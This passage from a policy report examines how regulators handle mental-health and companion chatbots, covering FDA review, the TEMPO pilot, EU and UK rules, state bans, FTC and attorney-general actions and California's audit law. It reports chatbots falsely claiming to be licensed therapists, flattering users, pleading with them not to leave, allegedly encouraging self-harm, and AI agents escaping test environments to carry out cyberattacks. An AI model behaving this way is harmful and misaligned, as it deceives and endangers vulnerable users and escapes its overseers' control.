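| For children and adolescents | Patients of 21 and under | Much riskier than for adults; strong discomfort with any use without a prescription |

The committee saw benefits in the first version, especially for rural patients and others with little access to care. But it did not think poor access justified accepting weak evidence. Some members worried that underserved people would end up with chatbots while everyone else got clinicians.

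Much of the advice on trials concerned the comparison group. Researchers often compare users of a mental health app with people on a waiting list, who get nothing yet. That makes the app look good, because its users get attention and some hope of improvement. The committee wanted a tougher comparison. For the over-the-counter versions, it discussed requiring proof that the chatbot performs as well on its own as with a human involved.

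The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee also wanted trials to measure more than scores on a depression questionnaire, including how well patients function in daily life and the rate of false negatives, in which a chatbot misses a sign of danger. Members wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, because a trial that turns away suicidal patients cannot show how the chatbot responds to them. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members also agreed that independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

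After release, the committee wanted the company to watch for changes in the chatbot's behaviour, overuse and a drift away from its approved purpose. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm, and the prescriber should be able to see how the patient was using the product. Nobody settled how often to retest a chatbot after an update. Zuckerman said that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible, particularly for an agency short of staff. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, suggested that developers test continuously and the FDA audit their process. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT preferred requiring companies to open a technical interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could run their own tests.

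The FDA has adopted neither Jacobson's proposal nor the MIT proposal. Jacobson's would make the FDA much like the auditor in Adam's Law, checking documents and procedures more than the AI's replies. The MIT proposal would bring outsiders into the regulator's work, and I suspect it would catch more problems, since outsiders have no launch date to meet.

The committee thought the label should tell users that the therapist is not human, what the product is for, what its limits are and what to do in a crisis. It should also explain how their data is handled and what evidence there is for the product. Several speakers doubted that a label would be enough. Trainum said that people often ignore frequent alerts, and committee member Tom Maddox argued that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do. Zuckerman noted that the imaginary patient had already refused therapy against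 a doctor's advice and might not heed a warning label either.

### What the FDA has authorized so far

The FDA has not authorized any generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of AI devices on September 29, 2026, and found 1,614 authorizations, none for such a product. Moen writes for the maker of a wellness app, but a spokesperson for the US health department separately told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI device for any purpose.

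The list alone would not prove this, because the FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its summaries of authorized devices and warns that it is not comprehensive. There is also a dispute about a device from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025 for use outside mental health. The consultancy Innolitics describes it as a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. By its account, the device converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol, which may explain why the health department doesn't count it. Whether or not it counts, no chatbot for depression, anxiety or any other psychiatric illness has yet passed the strictest review in the US system.

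That could mean the bar is working, but many companies have kept their products in the wellness category, where they need no permission. Levy Friedman described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while they wait for clearer rules, and added that nobody wants to be the guinea pig.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The clearer rules have not arrived, but on August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the paper, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

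The paper rates each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, in four ascending levels: it only gives information, such as a risk score; it gives information that pushes the user towards a particular action; it takes actions under a clinician's supervision; or it acts alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

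Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces examples from the FDA's paper that show why both axes matter. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, though both only give information. A system that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

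Several details in the paper seem well suited to therapy chatbots, though it is not specifically about them. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Functions that patients use directly may count as riskier, because patients cannot check the output as a clinician could. Reviewers would consider how a long conversation could plausibly develop, including from harmless information to instructions. They would also penalize a device for sending everyone to the emergency department.

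The imaginary depression chatbot is hard to place on the two axes because the risk of its replies can change within minutes. A suggestion to take a walk is low on both. If the same chatbot tells a user that thoughts of death are normal and will pass, it steers that person away from help, and the mistake could be fatal. A sensible reviewer would presumably rate the product by its most dangerous plausible reply, which would put nearly every therapy chatbot near the top of the second axis.

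The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evidence, modelled on the way medicine assesses doctors. Nobody can test a chatbot on every sentence a user might type, just as nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet. The company would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through a large set of tests. These cover ten abilities, including recognising an emergency, staying within the product's purpose under emotional manipulation, admitting uncertainty and working equally well for different groups of people. The scorers, whether people or an AI model, should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

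The company would then confirm the results in settings closer to real care, using past patient records, conversations with trained actors, or a full prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. Actors are an interesting option for mental health because medical schools already use them to examine students. Unlike a fixed question, an actor can react to a bad reply, but someone who acts out despair for an hour can't fully stand in for a patient who has lived with it for months.

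The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is the most divisive idea in the paper. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions and has campaigned for this change since 2024, strongly supports it. The company is not neutral, but its argument is reasonable. A premarket study examines one version of a product that will soon change, while monitoring follows the version people use and can find failures that nobody predicted. Abrams had argued nearly the opposite at the committee meeting, saying that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later, and that companies should have to deal with changes in a chatbot's behaviour before it goes on sale.

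For chatbots that treat mental illness, whether monitoring catches a failure depends heavily on how common the failure is. If one conversation in 100,000 goes catastrophically wrong, clinicians who review a random sample of 1,000 have about a 1% chance of seeing even one such conversation. This kind of monitoring would be good at catching common faults, such as a tendency to flatter, but bad at catching rare disasters unless automated systems first picked out the suspicious conversations. A premarket trial with a few hundred patients would probably miss them too. So the case for the trade is better than Abrams allows, provided that the monitoring goes far beyond reviewing a random sample.

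The FDA's discussion paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which is the most important question for this subject. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out this omission and adds that the paper does not connect the two axes to the three risk classes or specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The law firm expects that formal policy could take months or years.

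The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October 19 deadline or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to avoid calling software a "device" when it falls outside the legal definition. Patient advocates want nearly the opposite. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing this fiscal year.

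### A pilot that lets patients go first

Some patients can already get AI therapy that the FDA has not reviewed in the usual way. In January 2026 the agency began taking requests to join a pilot called TEMPO, in which it agrees not to enforce certain requirements while a company collects data on real patients. The pilot is tied to a programme that pays providers for improvements in patients' health under Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people.

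The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists the requirements the agency can waive, mainly premarket authorization but also the rules on experimental devices and, depending on the product, possibly those on informed consent and ethics review boards. In exchange, a company must have a plan to limit risks and must report on how its device performs. The FDA expects the company to apply for authorization eventually, using data from the pilot. A device qualifies only if patients use it in outpatient care supervised by a clinician and it has no potential for serious risk to their health. The agency plans to admit about ten companies in each of four areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety.

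Four companies had joined the FDA pilot by the time MedTech Dive reported the admission of two behavioural health firms, Limbic and Sondermind. Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions, gets safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic says it gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

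This is more supervision than the committee's imaginary patient would have had, and it fits the members' advice to begin with clinicians closely involved. People need only a landline to use it, which matters for the isolated older people that most apps never reach. Still, a treatment for clinically significant depression is an odd fit for a programme for devices without serious risk. The risk is presumably low enough because a clinician is supervising. But Limbic's chief executive also presents the AI as a way for each clinician to support many more patients, which would leave less time to supervise each one.

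The pilot will produce useful data about patients whom trials often leave out. It may not show whether the therapy works, because people with depression often improve over time anyway and the FDA's published terms do not require a comparison group. The committee would not have accepted a waiting list as the comparison, and a pilot with no comparison group would provide even weaker evidence.

### Europe and Britain

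The EU also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation excludes general-purpose software and apps for lifestyle and well-being, so ChatGPT and most companion apps are not regulated as medical devices there, as in the United States.

The EU differs in how it classifies software and who reviews it. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Other software is generally Class I, and its maker declares that it complies without outside review.

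EU guidance on medical software gives two examples relevant to therapy apps. A cognitive therapy program is in Class IIa if a specialist uses it to help decide on the therapy. If the program diagnoses depression and adapts the treatment by itself, it belongs in Class III, the highest-risk class. The FDA committee drew a similar line between supervised and autonomous use, but in the EU the distinction already affects classification. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including Rule 11.

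From Class IIa upwards, a company needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national authorities appoint to assess products, and the company chooses and pays its own. The European system therefore relies on private auditors for work that FDA staff do in the United States. A notified body can refuse a certificate, and the product cannot legally go on sale without one. Once the product is on sale, its maker must report a death linked to it to the authorities within ten days.

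Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance specifically on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, developers consider whether the product has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a mental health condition, and how much the software does. An app that displays a self-help leaflet is unlikely to be a medical device, while one that uses AI to tailor treatment to the patient probably is. The guidance is more help than American developers have had from the FDA, although it still begins with the purpose the company chooses to state.

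British law is also based on older European rules that leave much software in Class I, so companies can often register a product without an outside review. Some get outside certification anyway. According to Fierce Healthcare, Limbic was the first company to get a mental health AI product certified in Class IIa in the UK. In another country, it operates under a promise of non-enforcement.

### States that forbid AI therapy

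Some US states are stricter than any device regulator. Device law would allow a machine to treat patients once its maker has proved that it works, but these states allow only licensed people to provide therapy, however strong the evidence for a chatbot.

The idea comes from professional licensing. A therapist needs a degree, supervised practice and a state licence, and has duties to patients that continue between sessions. If the therapist abuses a patient's trust, a board can revoke the licence. A chatbot has no comparable licence, and although its maker can be fined, no individual is accountable for what it tells a particular patient.

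Illinois passed the best-known ban on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar work, though some uses require the client's written consent. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, have therapeutic conversations with clients or produce treatment plans without their review. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials not presented as therapy.

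Nevada's law took effect a month earlier and applies more directly to companies. It bars them from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their system can provide such care. The first prohibition probably does not cover ChatGPT, even when a user treats it as a therapist, because a general assistant is not specifically programmed for therapy.

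| | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Therapy by anyone other than a licensed professional, with strict limits on the professional's use of AI | AI systems programmed to provide mental health care, and claims that an AI can provide it |
| Enforced by | The department that licenses professionals | The state's public and behavioural health division |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation |

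California's narrower rule, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using titles or design features that suggest a licensed professional is behind an AI's health advice. The boards that license those professionals can act against violations. The rule would seem to cover a companion persona that calls itself a therapist, but it would not stop the persona from giving the same advice without presenting itself as one.

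The first visible effect of Illinois's law forbidding AI therapy was that Slingshot AI blocked Ash, its chatbot for mental health conversations, in the state and urged would-be users to complain to their legislators. It is hard to say whether this made anyone safer. People in Illinois could still use a general assistant, which was not presented as a mental health product and which the state had no obvious way to regulate.

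The Illinois ban is also at odds with the federal pilot. In Limbic's service, an AI conducts the session and a clinician reviews it, but Illinois forbids AI to communicate therapeutically with clients even when a licensed therapist is in charge. The FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules would not help Limbic in Illinois unless an exception applies, because the agency has not authorized the product and cannot waive a state's licensing law.

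Patricia Areán, a former official at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested to the FDA committee that licensing could admit chatbots as well as exclude them. Reviewers would assess the development team, read transcripts or simulated sessions, and continue to monitor the chatbot after it was licensed, perhaps under the direction of professional organisations. This resembles the competency tests in the FDA's August paper, but it would need a person who could lose their licence. Chase Chick, who runs a counselling app, proposed holding licensed professionals accountable and requiring enough of them for the number of users, which would make therapy apps safer and much more expensive to run.

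## The case for consumer protection agencies

Consumer protection law covers almost anything a business sells, so a company can't avoid it by promising wellness instead of treatment, as it can with medical device law. The FTC has the same authority over a therapy app, a flirtatious companion and ChatGPT, and nobody has to decide first whether a conversation about grief counts as therapy. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), one of the agency's commissioners called chatbots "products like any other" whose makers must obey consumer law. The largest gap in the FTC's authority is charities, since the FTC Act mostly covers organisations run for profit.

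An agency can also investigate on suspicion alone, while a lawsuit over a death needs someone to bring it, and an isolated adult may leave nobody behind to sue. The agency can demand documents and testimony, then seek an order that changes the product for every user. FTC orders commonly last 20 years. In privacy cases, they have often required the company to hire an outside assessor to check on it regularly. A similar order against a chatbot company would amount to a compulsory audit.

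### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC needs to show only unfairness or deception, not both.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's point of view.

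A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The FTC's task is also easier than the Raines' because it can act on a likely injury without proving what caused a particular death.

A chatbot that tells a user it is a licensed therapist is making a false claim. The claim is clearly material, because people confide in a therapist and follow advice they might question from a program. The company would probably point to its notices that the characters are fictional. That answer is fair for an adult who set up a role play, but poor for a distressed 14-year-old who asked whether the therapist was real and got a licence number in reply.

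A harder issue is whether the company made the claim at all, since a user may have invented the persona and the model produced the words. The closest precedent is DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. But DoNotPay wrote its own advertisements. The FTC could allege unfairness instead, since a person who believes the licence is real has little reason to look for a real therapist, and a false licence has no benefit to offset that harm.

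A companion chatbot might discourage users from leaving by replying to "goodnight" that it will be lonely without them. Deception is a poor description of this tactic. Fraser and colleagues report that users typically know a companion is artificial and can become emotionally involved anyway, so the plea may work on people it has not fooled.

Unfairness fits better, but each part of the test raises a problem. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, so the agency would look for lost money or a danger to health. It might find lost money where an app uses these pleas to sell subscriptions, and a danger to health where an app keeps a suicidal teenager from talking to a parent. The company would respond that anyone can avoid the injury by closing the app, but the policy statement recognises that sellers can exert undue influence over highly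 susceptible people. The FTC would also have to weigh benefits, because a person in crisis sometimes needs to be kept talking.

The case for consumer protection agencies is much simpler when a user is trying to cancel a subscription. In 2024 Cerebral, an online mental health provider, agreed to pay more than $7 million after the FTC accused it of sharing patients' data and making subscriptions hard to cancel.

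The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can fine a company that breaks an FTC order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's privacy. The first chatbot maker to lose a Section 5 case might therefore face little more than an order to change its practices.

### The study of companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders went to six corporate groups. According to the FTC's announcement, the agency wanted to know how the companies:

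- make money from user engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test and monitor for harm, before and after release
- enforce their age limits
- tell users and parents about risks
- use personal information from conversations.

An auditor would want much the same list of companies. It includes the makers of general assistants because the FTC asked about chatbots "when acting as companions", regardless of how companies market them. But the study concentrates on children and teenagers and has little to do with isolated or mentally ill adults. It also leaves out specialist companion and therapy apps other than Character.AI.

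DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) explains that the FTC can go to federal court if a company ignores a 6(b) order, and that a company can petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order. The FTC does not use companies' answers for law enforcement, although what it learns can guide later cases. It usually publishes a staff report, often years later. Its study of social media companies took almost four years from orders to report, while its study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took one year.

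The FTC had not published the chatbot report by June 2026, and there has been no news of its publication since. In June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the report would give empirical evidence to legislators who had been relying on anecdotes and prominent cases. Miller and Swift (2026) add in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that the study will inform enforcement too, but that Ferguson signalled a cautious approach at first.

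### The 2026 investigation

The FTC has since taken more forceful action, though mostly on another problem. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), the investigation had begun that summer amid concern over AI agents that had escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

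On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the demands, but the details come from one unnamed person.

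None of those details is specifically about users in distress, but the demands could still turn up useful records. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own safeguard tests showed otherwise, the same set of documents might contain both the claim and the evidence against it that a deception case would need. The FTC could use those documents in court, unlike the answers to the 6(b) orders.

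### State attorneys general

States have brought more of the lawsuits. Each has its own consumer protection law, usually similar to Section 5 of the FTC Act, and most let the attorney general seek fines for a first violation. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told 13 technology companies in a letter that they would be held accountable for how their chatbots treated children.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In an October filing, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's chatbots had sometimes advised users to injure, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

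Several other states began investigating Character.AI after Megan Garcia's lawsuit and found potential violations of consumer and privacy law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that whoever buys the app could reverse the company's limits on minors, because those limits are voluntary. Unlike the company's own promises, a court order could be binding, but the states had not obtained one before the company ran out of money.

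The largest action so far came on October 14, 2026, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

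The legal theory is that OpenAI sold a dangerous product and lied about its safety. This gives the states an easier case to prove than the families have, because a state can win by showing that OpenAI's public statements about testing were false, even if it can't prove that ChatGPT caused a given death. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them. It will probably also raise defences from the private lawsuits based on free speech and users' earlier crises.

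Timing may help OpenAI, because all the allegations may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states respond that it is far from clear the current version is less dangerous. An audit of the new version would help settle that question and would take much less time than the lawsuits.

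The states are copying a strategy that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. That month Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement with nearly every state and to adopt new child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those cases were about social media, but they show that states can obtain sums that would worry even a very large company.

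### Privacy and online safety regulators abroad

Italy acted before any of these American cases. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the grounds as inadequate age checks, a weak legal basis for processing emotional data and too little openness about how the company used that data.

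The Italian authority is not a consumer agency, but privacy law gives it a similar advantage. Every chatbot processes personal data, so the product's label hardly matters. But the authority examines how Luka handled people's messages, and a company could handle messages lawfully while its chatbot gave terrible replies. American groups turned to consumer law in January 2025, filing a 67-page complaint against Luka with the FTC that alleged deceptive marketing and manipulative selling. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints.

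Australia's eSafety Commissioner has more direct powers. In October 2025 the commissioner sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. A company that ignores a notice risks fines of up to A$825,000 a day. Since March 2026 the commissioner has also enforced an industry code that covers companion chatbots. Fraser and colleagues consider the code strong on restricting access and content and very strong on accountability, but think it could do more about unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. They would add a general duty of care, which would make companies responsible for harms that the rules don't list.

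Britain's equivalent, Ofcom, has had a narrower remit. The Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users see each other's content, for search engines and for pornography. It can cover an app where people share characters they have made, but may not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one person. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, over whether it was keeping children away from pornography, not over how the chatbot responds to suicidal users. The following month the British government promised to bring all AI chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content.

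### What EU law forbids

EU consumer law already bans unfair commercial practices and gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that pressed a 13-year-old to hide self-harm from her parents could plausibly violate this ban. Regulators do not have to prove that the company intended the effect, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

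This ban protects isolated adults less than one might expect. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that loneliness, which anyone may experience, doesn't necessarily count as a specific social situation. A separate ban on manipulative techniques may cover a chatbot that exploits loneliness, but the regulator would have to show manipulation or deception. Otherwise, companion chatbots mainly have to tell users that they are talking to an AI. As with the goodnight message, people can know this and still find it hard to leave.

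The planned Digital Fairness Act could address this more directly, since it is meant to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and difficult cancellations. The Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to protect anyone for several years.

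### One company at a time

A court order against one chatbot company does not bind the others. In May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as doctors. The state sued under its medical licensing law, and *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026) quotes a provision under which the state need not show that anyone was injured. When a reporter tested other platforms a month later, chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all produced false Pennsylvania licence numbers, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026).

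Firms with legal departments may watch each other's cases and adjust, as defenders of enforcement would say, but finding five sites in a month suggests that smaller firms either hadn't noticed or weren't worried. One reporter checked the sites just by typing into them. An agency could run such tests routinely, although it would still have to bring a separate case against each company that failed.

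Consumer agencies also lack the FDA's clinical staff. The FTC mainly employs lawyers and economists, and hires medical experts when a case needs them. This hardly matters for a false claim to hold a licence, which anyone can check. But the unfairness test requires weighing benefits against injuries, which is partly a clinical judgment when the user is depressed.

Priorities change with politics too. All three commissioners who voted for the 6(b) orders were Republicans, because President Trump had removed both Democrats in March 2025. That December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the administration's policy on AI. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy about the accuracy of AI answers, which *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026) presented as a matter of political bias. Work on bias leaves staff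 less time for the chatbot study.

Some state attorneys general will probably stay interested even if the federal government does not. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, but the 40 in the bankruptcy case came from both parties.

Secrecy is another drawback. FTC investigations are normally confidential, the agency must protect trade secrets, and its 6(b) reports tend to combine companies' answers. A parent who reads the chatbot report may learn that some companies tested poorly without learning which. The FTC is more open when it settles a case, because it publishes the complaint and the order, whereas the public learned nothing from the Garcia settlement.

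### Overreach

Some critics think agencies already do too much. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), by Keith Fentonmiller, attacks the July proposal, under which AI developers would probably be guilty of false advertising if they steered a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect. Fentonmiller argues that such steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and compares the plan to the FTC's failed 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children. Congress curbed the agency's powers after that attempt.

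The proposal might even make chatbots less safe. A company that trains its model to answer some questions about suicide with a helpline number is steering it towards a goal other than accuracy. The FTC would let developers avoid liability by disclosing such goals clearly, but a company worried about liability might steer its model less instead.

Fentonmiller's objection is much weaker against ordinary consumer protection cases. He supports the action against DoNotPay, and the First Amendment does not protect false claims about what a company is selling, including a fake licence. The companion's plea at bedtime is closer to expression, and a court might well protect it.

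In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns of a moral panic. With nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced, Ambrose expects a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children much, and would prefer transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Consumer protection agencies can reply that they need no new bill and must prove a misleading claim or a likely injury each time, which guards fairly well against panic. The patchwork objection is harder to answer, because eight state courts could order eight different sets of changes to the same chatbot. OpenAI is already asking the states for industry-wide policies.

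## The case for audits that the law requires and private auditors carry out

A statute can bind every large chatbot company on the same day and give each a deadline for an inspection. The inspection doesn't have to wait for a death or a complaint, and it goes ahead regardless of who won the last election. California took this approach in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, and two acts about auditors. The state writes the rules, and the companies hire and pay outside auditors to check whether the companies follow them.

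The best reason to use private auditors is that the state doesn't have enough people who could do the work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis for California's senators, points to the state's "limited resources and expertise" and concludes that audits will work only if qualified outsiders are available. A legal duty to buy audits would create demand for them, and Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the committee that people usually move into a new market to meet demand.

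Officials with strong powers of their own also want help from outside auditors. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to accept outside audits that regulators could review. They also wanted independent testers to be able to publish findings without the company's approval, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

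A company also can't avoid a legal duty by promising wellness instead of treatment or by leaving its safeguards untested. A court might later use the written record of risks that Adam's Law requires to judge whether the company took reasonable care.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the acts on auditors and co-wrote Adam's Law, compares AI audits with financial ones. The comparison supports auditing before harm occurs, since investors don't wait for a company to collapse before they have its books checked. It is weaker on what auditors should check, because accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, but nobody has an equivalent rule on how much flattery is too much for a lonely 14-year-old.

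### What the company must do first

Most of Adam's Law sets out what an auditor would check. Descriptions of the law are often out of date because lawmakers rewrote it heavily in the last weeks before it passed. For example, the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page mentions a yearly risk assessment and a yearly public report from the attorney general, but the enacted text further down the page contains neither.

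From July 1, 2027, a company that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

- physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

The company has to summarize its test results and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found and document them.

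The second kind of harm, emotional harm, counts only if it would be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A child who is already depressed may be badly hurt by a reply that would barely affect most children, and a company could read the definition as permission to ignore that child. Physical harm has no such limit, so suicide and self-harm count whoever the child is.

The law also sets default limits on the chatbot that only a parent can change. The chatbot can't carry memories between conversations, send push notifications, or talk to a child for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. It may keep some memory for users aged 16 and over if the company has effective controls to stop that memory from weakening the safeguards.

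The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 things, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. This list would probably cover the companion that pleads with a child not to say goodnight, without the long argument about unfairness that the FTC would need to make.

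Some of these rules are easy to audit. Anyone with access to the settings can check whether the one-hour limit works. The rule on "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" is much harder to audit, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about what counts.

A company that keeps children out avoids nearly all of this. As Eichen and Leong explain, it only has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. It can rely mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For web browser users, it will have to meet a standard that the attorney general is still writing. The draft rules don't accept a user's own statement of age.

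### The audit and its readers

A chatbot that launches after the first deadline, January 1, 2029, needs an audit before release. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit under another law counts if its scope is similar enough.

The auditor reports whether the company has set up the required policies and followed them. The report must describe the safeguards and the tests of their effectiveness, assess the internal controls in detail, and identify any material departure from the law. The company must keep the underlying documents while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

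| Reader | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The full report | On completion |
| The attorney general | A summary from the company | Within 30 business days |
| The public | A shorter summary on the company's website | Within 90 days |
| The attorney general, for cause | The full report, with redactions for trade secrets and privacy | Within 30 business days of asking |

The company submits the summary to the attorney general, and a senior officer confirms that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The summary must include the auditor's findings on material departures from the law, but the company can choose the wording, and a state lawyer who reads a bland summary may never see a reason to ask for the full report. If the attorney general obtains the full report, it stays confidential, although the state can use it to enforce the law.

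Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. It isn't clear how a court would count the children affected by a missed audit. If it counted every child on a service with 100,000 of them, the maximum for negligence would be $500 million, but if it counted only the children harmed by the missing audit, it might find none.

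Families can sue only over harm caused by violations of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful replies, so they can't sue because an audit was late or careless. The audit may still help them, because the law makes the attorney general's copy confidential but does not expressly protect the company's copy from discovery. The company must also keep certain records of conversations about self-harm for at least three years, similar to the records Megan Garcia had to fight for. This includes cases where the company knows that a child has died because of the chatbot.

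### Two versions of the same section
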